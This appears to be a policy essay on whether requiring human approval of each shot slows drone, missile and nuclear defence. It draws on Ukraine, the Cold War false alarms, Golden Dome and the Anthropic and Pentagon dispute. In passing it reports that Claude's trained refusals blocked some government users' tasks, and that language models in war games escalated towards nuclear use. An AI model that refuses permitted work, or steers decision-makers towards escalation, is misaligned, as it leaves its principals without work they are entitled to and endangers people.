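The jets have made interceptor speed more important. If a jet flies at 500 km/h and the defenders detect it 15 km away, the same distance as in the earlier Shahed example, the decision window shrinks from 193 seconds to about 47, which is still enough to review a lone drone. But the interceptor in that example is slower than the jet, so it can't give chase if it misses. RUSI warned in 2025 that jets might pass before interceptors could climb high enough to meet them. The American company Powerus now wants to build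 interceptors with rocket or jet engines, according to *Fast-flying Shahed drones spur new class of interceptors* (Williams, 2026).

In the meantime, Ukraine relies heavily on crewed fighters. Its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, credits F-16s with shooting down 40% of the jet drones, which are the hardest to catch. This makes the F-16 the most important single weapon against them, and a human pilot decides to fire each of its missiles. Drapatyi complains that the F-16s are short of air-to-air missiles.

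Cost limits how many missiles any country can fire at drones. A Patriot interceptor costs $5 million and a Shahed $100,000, according to UNITED24 Media. The Octopus interceptor drone costs less than a tenth as much as the drones it is meant to destroy, according to European Pravda's *UK reveals plans to manufacture interceptor drones for Ukraine* (2025). But cheap interceptors have a short range. If a country concentrates them in one place, attackers can go around them, and if it spreads them along a whole border, it needs many thousands. Ukraine can shoot down drones gradually as a raid crosses hundreds of kilometres of its territory, which the Baltic states can't do.

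Human decisions have also delayed the defence much earlier, at the production stage. Factories were ready to make the Octopus interceptor in February 2025, but a dispute within the Ukrainian government over intellectual property held up production until the autumn, through a summer of severe Russian raids. Those months of delay probably did more harm than the seconds spent approving each launch.

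Approval could still be the limiting factor in the last few kilometres. If several jet-powered drones appeared from behind the hill in the earlier gun example, the crew would have about 17 seconds to decide, compared with more than a minute for a propeller-driven Shahed. Two reviewers could check four of the drones at eight seconds each, but the crew would have to fire at a fifth drone without review or let it pass. The gun may not be able to engage that many in time anyway.

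### Has anyone measured the cost in lives?

The Cipher Brief essay claims that requiring a person to approve every intercept in a saturation attack "can result in more civilian and military casualties" than supervised autonomy. It gives no data for this claim, though it criticises the debate as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". It doesn't compare two defences, or identify a drone that got through because someone was slow to approve a shot.

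The claim is plausible for the gun in the example above but weaker for Octopus, the interceptor drone the essayist uses to illustrate it. The essayist contrasts human approval with a machine that can fire "within fractions of a second", but an interceptor still has to fly to its target. Shaheds sometimes fly at 13,000 feet, about 4 km. An interceptor climbing at 100 metres per second would take 40 seconds to reach that height, so saving a few seconds at launch would help less than it would with a gun.

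National statistics can't show whether human approval slows defence against drones, because the share of drones intercepted also depends on weather, detection and ammunition. Civilian deaths are even less informative, because Russia's missiles cause them too. Fenbert reports that civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95% higher than a year earlier, but Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles over the autumn, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). RUSI assessed in 2025 that missiles did most of the heavy damage.

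A useful study would record when each target could be engaged, when someone approved the shot and whether an interceptor was available. A drone that got through would count against human approval only if an interceptor was ready and waiting for that approval. With Merops, an army could run similar sites in manual and automated modes and count both the drones that got through and the mistaken engagements. Neither RUSI nor Bower and Martire provide such measurements, and the Cipher Brief essay doesn't cite any.

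### Oversight among eight bottlenecks

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, gives human approval more weight. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he examines what holds back military AI, using autonomous drones as his example. He identifies eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. For autonomous systems that carry munitions, he expects oversight "to be the tightest".

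Steckler's evidence for this comes from air strikes. Pilots described waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Their commanders were deciding whether to attack people on the ground, often with civilians nearby. Shooting down a drone is usually a simpler decision, and Steckler notes that crews acting in self-defence could already fire without the normal clearance. He asks whether an autonomous system can ever count as acting in self-defence, a question that existing rules of engagement don't answer.

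Steckler based his ranking on interviews and his own experience rather than on measured delays. Much of his study describes obstacles that arise long before any decision to fire. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds, and two officials involved blamed bureaucracy. The best object-detection software that fits on a small device performs roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one warship captain put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

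These obstacles can shrink when the need is urgent. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the US Army made Merops an official procurement programme in 142 days. Steckler thinks full autonomy can save lives when a missile threatens a population centre, but he doesn't want to treat oversight as just another obstacle to remove. He warns that handing over lethal decisions carelessly would make conflict more likely.

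### Jammed links and slow people

Much of the autonomy in drones used in Ukraine is meant to cope with jamming and has little to do with slow decisions. Manufacturers add terminal guidance, which lets a drone that has lost its link continue towards a target the pilot has already selected, however long the pilot took to choose it. Some units solve the same problem without autonomy by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam.

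A drone may need an autonomous function because its radio link is jammed or because it must act before a person could answer. One way to separate the two reasons is to ask whether the drone would still need the function with a perfect radio link. If it would, the reason is speed. Most of the examples from Ukraine involve jamming. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. This large gain comes from keeping attack drones on course, not from skipping a decision.

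Ukraine also wants autonomy because it is short of soldiers. Its frontline units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, according to the Cipher Brief essay, and Russia hunts drone operators. The defence minister's near-term plan is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual goal. The near-term plan protects the operators and keeps them in the decision, but it makes the drones more dependent on their communication links.

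Terminal guidance would be compatible with a rule requiring a person to choose the target before launch, but not with one requiring approval just before impact if the link to the operator had already failed. Blaze's late confirmation is therefore good for speed, but jamming can block it. Approval at launch avoids that problem but relies on older information.

### Mistakes in crowded skies

Bower and Martire consider it difficult to identify friendly forces, especially where several interceptor teams cover the same area. Steckler describes the Ukrainian front as full of friendly fire and radio interference, with hundreds of systems operating at once. He doesn't separate the machines' errors from their operators' errors, so his account doesn't provide an error rate for automatic defences.

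AI image recognition is another likely source of errors. In one test, US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. That camera wasn't part of a drone defence, but interceptors also use image recognition, and must do so at high speed and in bad weather. In April 2026, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality", citing expensive radars and unreliable AI models. They also thought crews should master the basic skills before relying on such aids. The Army has since adopted Merops, so Bower and Martire's view of the cost may already be too pessimistic.

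The harm from a mistake depends on what else is flying. Shooting down a friendly drone wastes equipment, but F-16s now hunt the same jet-powered drones as interceptors do, and an automatic system that mistakes an F-16 for a drone could kill the pilot. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, but crews defending a Gulf city may have airliners overhead, so a setting that is safe enough for Merops in Ukraine could be too dangerous in the Gulf.

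## Does the objection hold for a missile attack on a homeland?

An intercontinental missile takes a little under half an hour to reach its target, so a government under attack has far longer to respond than a ship facing a sea-skimming missile. The argument about speed still sounds most compelling here, because one missile could destroy a city. But people who make it often don't distinguish between shooting the missile down and firing missiles back at the attacker. An interceptor launched too late lets a warhead through, whereas even an immediate counterattack can't stop warheads already in flight.

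### Shooting the missile down

A ballistic missile's engines burn during the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase, and satellites can detect their heat. In the next phase, midcourse, the warhead coasts through space for about 20 minutes. It then re-enters the atmosphere shortly before impact. Current American defences against ballistic missiles work in midcourse or later, according to an article in The Cipher Brief.

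Ground-based Midcourse Defense protects the United States itself, using interceptors in Alaska and California. It is designed to stop a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* explains. National Guard soldiers in Colorado and Alaska operate it for US Northern Command, and people decide whether to launch the interceptors.

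The crew has time to review the decision to fire. Suppose that satellites and radars need six minutes to detect the missile and establish its track, that an interceptor needs ten minutes to reach it, and that the last useful hit comes 25 minutes after launch. The crew then has nine minutes to decide. Using all nine would give up the chance to see whether the first interceptor had hit before firing another, but a one-minute review would take up little of that time. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave much less time, because its whole flight might last only 10 or 15 minutes.

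Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, could change this. It is supposed to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well, and a plan from that year had three layers of interceptors on land and one in space. The interceptors in space would hit a missile during boost, before it could release decoys. Solid-fuel intercontinental missiles typically boost for about 170 seconds, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, a paper on space-based interceptors for an American Physical Society meeting. A missile could reach American cities with an even shorter boost.

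In that time, the defence has to notice the launch, recognise it as a threat and decide to fire, as an expert told Scientific American, and the interceptor then has to reach the missile. If the interceptor must hit within 160 seconds and the sensors need 45 seconds to form a track, 115 seconds remain for both the decision and the interceptor's flight. Each second a person spends deciding reduces the distance the interceptor can cover.

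The defence could make up for this by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the area each interceptor can cover, and so to the square of its flight time. On these assumptions, an eight-second review would require about 16% more interceptors than an instant decision. A 30-second review would require 83% more, and a one-minute review more than four times as many. The actual increases would be somewhat larger, because interceptors need time to accelerate.

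Human review of a boost-phase shot is therefore possible in principle but may be too expensive. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the $185 billion Golden Dome programme, says the United States won't build the space-based interceptors unless they are affordable (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*). Before he decides, companies must pass four tests, the last of which is to show that their interceptors work as part of Golden Dome (Breaking Defense, 2026).

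Officials have said little about who would approve these shots. In 2025, they discussed using AI to control Golden Dome's fire but gave no details of what this would mean in practice, according to Defense One (2025). Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, suggested moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described on a podcast having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and said that a human operator might be unable to identify the target by eye. He argued that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and the machine would be "trying to hit something that's trying to get you", SecurityWeek reports.

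This is a good argument for midcourse interception, since very little in space resembles a warhead heading for the United States. It is weaker for the boost phase, when a missile can look like a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts. A mistaken shot could destroy another country's spacecraft above its own territory and might start the war that the shield was meant to prevent. Automatically checking a list of announced space launches would reduce this danger without delaying the shot. A commander could also keep the automatic mode off until a serious crisis arose.

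### Firing back

Retaliation has a time limit only if a government wants to fire its land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. The United States keeps that option for its missiles in silos. It also has missile submarines at sea, which an attacker can't easily find and which could respond hours or days later. The best argument for a fast decision is that it helps deterrence, because an enemy might be more tempted to attack if it expected to destroy the other side's weapons before anyone could order their use. Submarines greatly weaken this argument, though they still need a surviving leader to give the order and working communications to receive it.

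A false alarm is much more dangerous here than in missile defence. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because data simulating one had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though President Carter wasn't aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and established within about six minutes that the attack wasn't real.

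In June 1980, a faulty computer chip replaced zeros with 2s in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. Displays at some command centres showed 2 missiles and then 220, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screens and the sensors showed no attack.

Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, describes one of the American false alarms in his memoirs, although accounts differ on which one. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide reported that the other warning systems showed nothing.

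The best-known Soviet case happened on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and by his own account he decided in about five minutes that it wasn't. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but it was too early for that to rule out an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

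Petrov was partly guessing, and three lucky outcomes don't prove that people will catch the next error. But a machine programmed to retaliate on those warnings would have started a nuclear war each time. A machine programmed only to intercept would have fired at missiles that weren't there, which would have been alarming but much less destructive.

The earlier formula for when review is worthwhile compares the errors a reviewer catches with the attackers that get through because of the delay. Delaying retaliation does not let any more of the missiles already in flight get through, and a wrong decision could kill millions of people, so review is worthwhile even if the reviewer rarely catches an error.

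### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use them. Their statement wasn't a treaty and provided no means of checking compliance. Russia has made no comparable joint statement with the United States.

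The Trump administration intends to keep the American pledge, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). A senior defence official told the reporters that a human remains in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons".

Congress may put part of this into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand's bill would ban. It is also narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Slotkin's bill would likewise keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, according to Responsible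 Statecraft.

These promises don't restrict interceptors that carry no nuclear warhead, so a government could let Golden Dome fire automatically without breaking any of the promises.

### Control with only minutes to decide

A president who has six minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, with advisers urging a launch, is formally in control but may have little chance to exercise judgment. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI would give leaders more time by analysing warning data faster, as some people hope. A system with an excellent test record can still raise a rare false alarm, sometimes through an error that no person would make. Staff would have to check its warnings before anyone acted on them, and they would need longer if they couldn't see how the system had reached its answer.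 The checking could use up all the time the AI had saved.

This is a serious problem if AI replaces the older ways of detecting an attack. If AI instead compares data from separate sensors and flags any disagreement, it could speed up the kind of check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

AI could also influence leaders through its advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that many leading language models quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons in a war game at King's College London. Paul Dean of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that such advice could sway the person who makes the decision.

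Amoroso and colleagues call the shortage of time in nuclear warning "inherent" and contrast it with a shortage that commanders create. Their example of a created shortage is Israel's use of AI to recommend bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source told journalists that reviewers there often spent about 20 seconds on each target, and another described pressure to approve more targets.

But the shortage of time in nuclear warning is only partly inherent. Although physics fixes a missile's flight time, governments choose whether to try to launch their own missiles before it arrives. A president who is prepared to wait and respond from submarines can take hours to decide. If people have little real control because the decision is rushed, a government can fix that by giving up the plan to launch within minutes, whereas handing the decision to a machine would reduce their control further.

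### The missile in the Anthropic dispute

A hypothetical missile attack became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had supplied US defence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. The first prohibition was in effect a private rule requiring human review, since it allowed Claude to help people plan a strike but not to select and attack a target by itself. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

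Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

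A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar account, except that the threat was an intercontinental missile and the meeting was in January. In that version, Amodei's answer amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out".

Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have let its models support missile defence. In a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

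Michael's public account partly supports the company. He said in the podcast that Anthropic had offered an exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't list every use the military might need over the next 20 years. In a sworn declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Both statements could be true if the company first suggested a phone call and later agreed to a written exception, but no public recording settles what Amodei said.

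An exception for missile defence depends on distinguishing defensive weapons from offensive ones. Michael also wrote in an email to Amodei that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between the two, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does distinguish them, since it exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

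The hypothetical also assumes that Anthropic's permission would matter at the moment of firing. Its limits on military users were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down once it was deployed. An officer who ignored the contract in order to stop a missile would have risked a legal dispute afterwards, but Anthropic couldn't have prevented the shot.

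A refusal by the model itself would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and this training has more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In one case, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which should find most refusals but can't rule out one in a situation nobody thought to test.

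### The court cases

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases. On 27 August, the California court set aside one designation. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the record contained no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

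The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the second law covers any supplier that might, even with good intentions, manipulate a product so that it fails to work as the government needs. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

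On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither will determine whether a person must approve a missile-defence shot.

### A supplier's consent as review

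A phone call to a supplier during an attack would be a very poor form of review. The executive who answered would have no radar picture, no place in the chain of command and no legal responsibility for the shot. A five-minute call would use up more than half of the nine-minute window in the earlier example and the entire window for a boost-phase interceptor. These are objections only to using a company as the reviewer, because a trained officer at a console could approve or refuse the same shot in seconds.

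Consent before deployment, by contrast, adds no time to an engagement. A supplier may also know better than its customer how a model fails. Amodei's stated objection was that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have checked that claim as it would check a test result.

Vague limits can still cause trouble in combat if a commander doesn't know whether they cover a particular defence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates such uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Clear written permission would remove the uncertainty for missile defence, but not for unforeseen uses.

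A supplier's refusal is also weak protection for the public, because it binds only that supplier's customers. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the military could turn to them for the uses Anthropic had refused.

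## Are adversaries really unconstrained, and does that put the reviewed side at a disadvantage?

An essayist in The Cipher Brief warns, "Our adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than we are", and adds that a force under full human control would lose to such an enemy. The essay doesn't name a Chinese, Russian or Iranian weapon that fires without human approval. Even if such weapons are common, that wouldn't by itself show that they leave a defender with less time.

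### What China, Russia and Iran say and field

Russia has the clearest official position. Its delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons, which he said had big advantages, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. He also said that human control was important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should choose its own form of control.

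Russia has also fielded drones that can choose targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and said its main feature was the ability to search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists found a small commercial AI computer inside. Ukraine has an interest in stressing the threat, but the hardware is good evidence of what the drone can do. It doesn't show how often Russian operators let the drone choose, what kinds of target they allow, or how often it attacks the wrong thing. Like most autonomy in this war, the drone's is probably meant mainly to cope with jamming.

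Russia doesn't seem to have a secret technical lead. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper from the German think tank cep, cites research showing that the Russian military depends on civilian AI models that developers in other countries have published for anyone to use.

China's position rules out very little, although it sounds stricter. In papers submitted to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, China described an autonomous weapon as unacceptable if it meets all five of these conditions: it is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expect. Phalanx doesn't meet at least two of them, because a sailor can switch it off and it doesn't learn. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five, so China could accept a ban on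 such weapons and give up almost nothing.

Chinese warships carry automatic last-line guns much like Phalanx. In 2020, a state-owned Chinese defence company showed a truck launching a swarm of attack drones, but the launch didn't show whether people or software would pick the targets. China's rules of engagement are secret, and its forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't examine wreckage as they can in Ukraine.

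The structure of China's armed forces could make its leaders either wary of autonomous weapons or drawn to them. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, political officers share authority with commanders, and the leadership prizes central control. Leaders may therefore not want a weapon that acts without orders. But if they distrust junior officers, they may prefer a machine that does exactly what headquarters programmed. Outsiders cannot tell which concern matters more to them.

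Iran's basic Shahed attack drone flies to coordinates that someone enters before launch, so a person chooses the target, perhaps hours before the strike. Iran has also made an anti-aircraft missile, known to the US military as the 358, which circles in a chosen area until its sensors find an aircraft. American forces seized several on their way to Yemen. The person who launches a 358 chooses the area but not the specific aircraft, so the launch is pre-authorisation with rather loose limits.

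Iran's orders required the operator who shot down flight 752 to get permission before firing. Even at the height of a crisis, this rule was stricter than the one the United States imposes on a ship using Phalanx. The operator fired without permission, but the case is still hard to reconcile with the idea that America's adversaries do without human review.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, activists said drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts, but there had been no widespread rollout. The United States doesn't require approval of each defensive shot. Any American disadvantage would therefore come from a future rule, and its size would depend on what that rule covered.

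### An attacker deliberates before launch

A missile flies at the same speed whether a general spent a week deciding to fire it or a computer decided in a millisecond. The earlier formula for the decision window therefore doesn't include the attacker's deliberation time, and the subsonic missile in the earlier example leaves the crew 56 seconds either way.

Deciding faster helps when two sides react to each other continuously, as fencers do, because the quicker side gains with every exchange. A ship and an incoming missile have only one exchange, and the attacker has finished deciding before it begins. Much of the talk about faster decision cycles overlooks this difference.

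Warning before launch is a partial exception. If satellites or spies detect an attacker's preparations, a slow decision by the attacker gives defenders hours to bring crews to their stations and put fighters in the air. A faster decision shortens that warning. But the attacker still has to move and fuel its missiles, and political leaders usually take longer to decide whether to start a war than to decide on any single launch.

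### What an attacker gains from automation

Automation lets one operator control more weapons. A drone flown by video needs a pilot's full attention, so a hundred pilots can fly only a hundred drones at a time. If each pilot could supervise ten, the same unit could send a thousand. The decision window for each drone would stay the same, but the defenders would have a tenth as much time to review each one.

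The Shahed drone shows the limits of this argument. It never needed a pilot, so the size of Russia's raids depends on how many drones its factories can build and its crews can launch.

Coordination can hurt a defence even when the number of weapons stays the same. The two reviewers in the earlier illustration can check 60 Shahed-type drones that arrive in six groups of ten, five minutes apart, but 12 go unreviewed if all 60 arrive together. An attacker can make them arrive together without AI, by launching the drones with the farthest to fly first. Weapons that communicate do better when the attack doesn't go to plan, for instance because one drone can take over the target of another that the defenders have shot down.

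Choosing targets in flight is the only one of these abilities that directly shortens the window, and only under some rules of engagement. Suppose a gun crew is tracking a propeller-driven drone that circles 2 km away, and may fire only once it turns towards them. If the gun has to hit the drone by the time it is 1 km away, and the shells take two seconds to get there, the crew has about 18 seconds from the turn to fire, compared with more than a minute in the earlier example of a drone coming over a hill. But if the crew may fire at any hostile drone within range, the window opens when they identify the drone, so turning late doesn't help the attacker.

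Decision speed matters far more when both sides are hunting each other. If two tanks sight each other at the same moment, the one whose crew must wait eight seconds for approval may never fire. Delay also matters when the target can move. A missile launcher can drive a long way during the waits for permission that Steckler's pilots described, so an enemy without that delay would hit targets that the reviewing side would miss.

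The premise about adversaries is therefore strongest for attacks on mobile targets and fights between armed vehicles, and weakest for shooting down a missile already in flight, the example its proponents use most often. Several proponents, including the Cove essayist, want to keep a person in control of drone strikes, where an enemy's faster decisions could put their own side at a disadvantage.

### The automation game

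Even a government that gains little from automation might adopt it out of fear that its rival will. Küsters and Conradie describe the problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. If Western forces accept human review and their adversaries don't, Western forces are slowed and get no restraint in return. Economists call a promise that the other side can't check "cheap talk".

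A simple two-player game with invented numbers illustrates the assumptions. Suppose a side that automates alone gains 3 points of military advantage and its rival loses 4. Each side's automation also subtracts 2 points from both sides' results because of mistaken shots and accidental escalation. If both automate, the military advantages cancel out but both sets of mistakes remain. In each cell, A's result comes first.

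| | B keeps review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| A automates | 1, −6 | −4, −4 |

A is better off automating whatever B does, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if B holds back and −4 instead of −6 if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and get −4 each, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people have in mind when they say a country can't risk holding back alone.

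Now suppose that automating alone gains a side only 1 point of advantage. Its own mistakes bring its total down to −1, so neither side wants to be the first to give up review, and mutual restraint is now stable. Mutual automation is also stable, because a side that returned to review alone would fall from −4 to −6. Which of the two outcomes they settle into depends on whether they trust each other.

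How much trust they need can be calculated. Call the lone automator's gain g, the other side's loss l, and the cost of each side's mistakes c. When c lies between g and l, a side should keep review as long as it puts the chance that its rival is automating below

(c − g) / (l − g)

If dropping review brings a military gain of 1 when the rival keeps it, avoids a military loss of 4 when the rival drops it, and leads to mistakes that do 2 units of harm, each side should keep review unless the chance that its rival will drop it is above one in three. If the mistakes would do more harm than either military effect, as they clearly would with automatic nuclear retaliation, each side should keep review even when it is certain that its rival won't.

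The argument that everyone must automate therefore holds only if the military gain outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes. Its proponents rarely try to estimate either.

The value of an automatic gun like Phalanx to a ship's crew depends on the missiles coming at them, and is the same whether the enemy's ships have automatic or manual guns. A navy therefore has little reason to base its decision to automate on what its rivals do. The gun also does little harm to a rival that isn't attacking, unless it fires at the wrong object. Many navies have automated their last-line defences without waiting for a treaty, and their rivals have had little reason to object.

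### Checking that a rival keeps its promise

In the game just described, inspectors would only have to convince each side that the chance of cheating was below one in three. Küsters and Conradie point to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which relied on satellites, on-site inspections and agreed ways of counting weapons.

Software is harder to inspect than warheads, because two systems with the same chips and code can behave very differently depending on how developers trained them. Many air-defence weapons also have both a manual and an automatic mode, so crews could switch every gun in a fleet to automatic the day after an inspector found them all set to manual. Inspectors can find out what a weapon can do much more easily than how its crew will use it in a war.

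Küsters and Conradie suggest four partial remedies. Developers could publish the results of tests in which experts try to make the models misbehave. Governments could monitor the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. States could report accidents involving military AI to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to do for dangerous encounters at sea. The most ambitious remedy is to build a standard set of limits into military AI and have an independent body audit them. Küsters and Conradie concede that a developer can stage a test and that an army can disable the limits once the auditors have left.

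Monitoring computer chips seems poorly suited to this problem. The V2U needed only a small computer of the kind sold for ordinary robots, and no treaty is likely to require counting those. Accident reports seem more useful because a prompt explanation of a mistaken shot could stop the other side from firing back, though the reports wouldn't prove that anyone was keeping a promise.

They would also focus a ban on weapons that leave no record linking what the machine did to a human decision. Keeping such a record doesn't slow an engagement. But an enemy wouldn't see the record during the war, so it would help courts and allies more than it would build trust between rivals.

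Rivals can also deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cheater gains 1 until the other side finds out and automates too, and then loses 4 in every later round. The threat of those losses is a good reason to comply if the rivalry lasts for decades, but a much weaker one if a surprise attack in the first round decides the war. Küsters and Conradie accept that reputation may matter little in an acute conflict.

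### The cost of escalation

People who make this objection usually leave accidental escalation out of c. The best-known attempt to study it is *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

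Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. This is worrying, since a captain who turns on automatic mode because missiles may be coming could appear to be preparing to attack, and the other side might then turn on its own automatic mode.

The RAND result comes from a single wargame, whose players knew that nobody would die. It shows that machine speed can cause escalation, but not how often it does.

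In most later studies, AI models play the leaders. Küsters and Conradie report that in Kenneth Payne's King's College London war game, mentioned earlier, no model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. The crisis escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible, although deterrence theory holds that credible threats should prevent a war. In a war game at Stanford, all five models tended to escalate, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

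These experiments are more relevant to AI advisers than to air defence. Phalanx can't decide to retaliate, and destroying a missile gives the attacker little new reason for anger. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and Küsters and Conradie warn that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real operations.

The danger with defensive weapons is that shooting down a crewed aircraft during a standoff could start a war. People make such mistakes too, so automation should be judged only by the errors it adds. The added risk is probably small for a gun restricted to fast objects diving at a ship, but it is larger for a long-range system that covers airspace where a rival's patrols fly.

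### How the UN talks treat defensive weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts finished three years of drafting on 4 September 2026. One controversy during the drafting was whether to leave out existing defensive systems, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a talk from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands on the work of the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

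The group's draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition included weapons that only destroy objects, but the draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

In September, the chair said for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. A gun built solely to stop missiles would therefore almost certainly be covered if it can choose its own targets.

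The December draft would not require a person to approve each shot by a weapon it covers. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should provide by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself, and by making sure that people can deactivate it in time. A commander sets these same limits in pre-authorisation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier asked delegations whether people could exercise control before the weapon selects a target.

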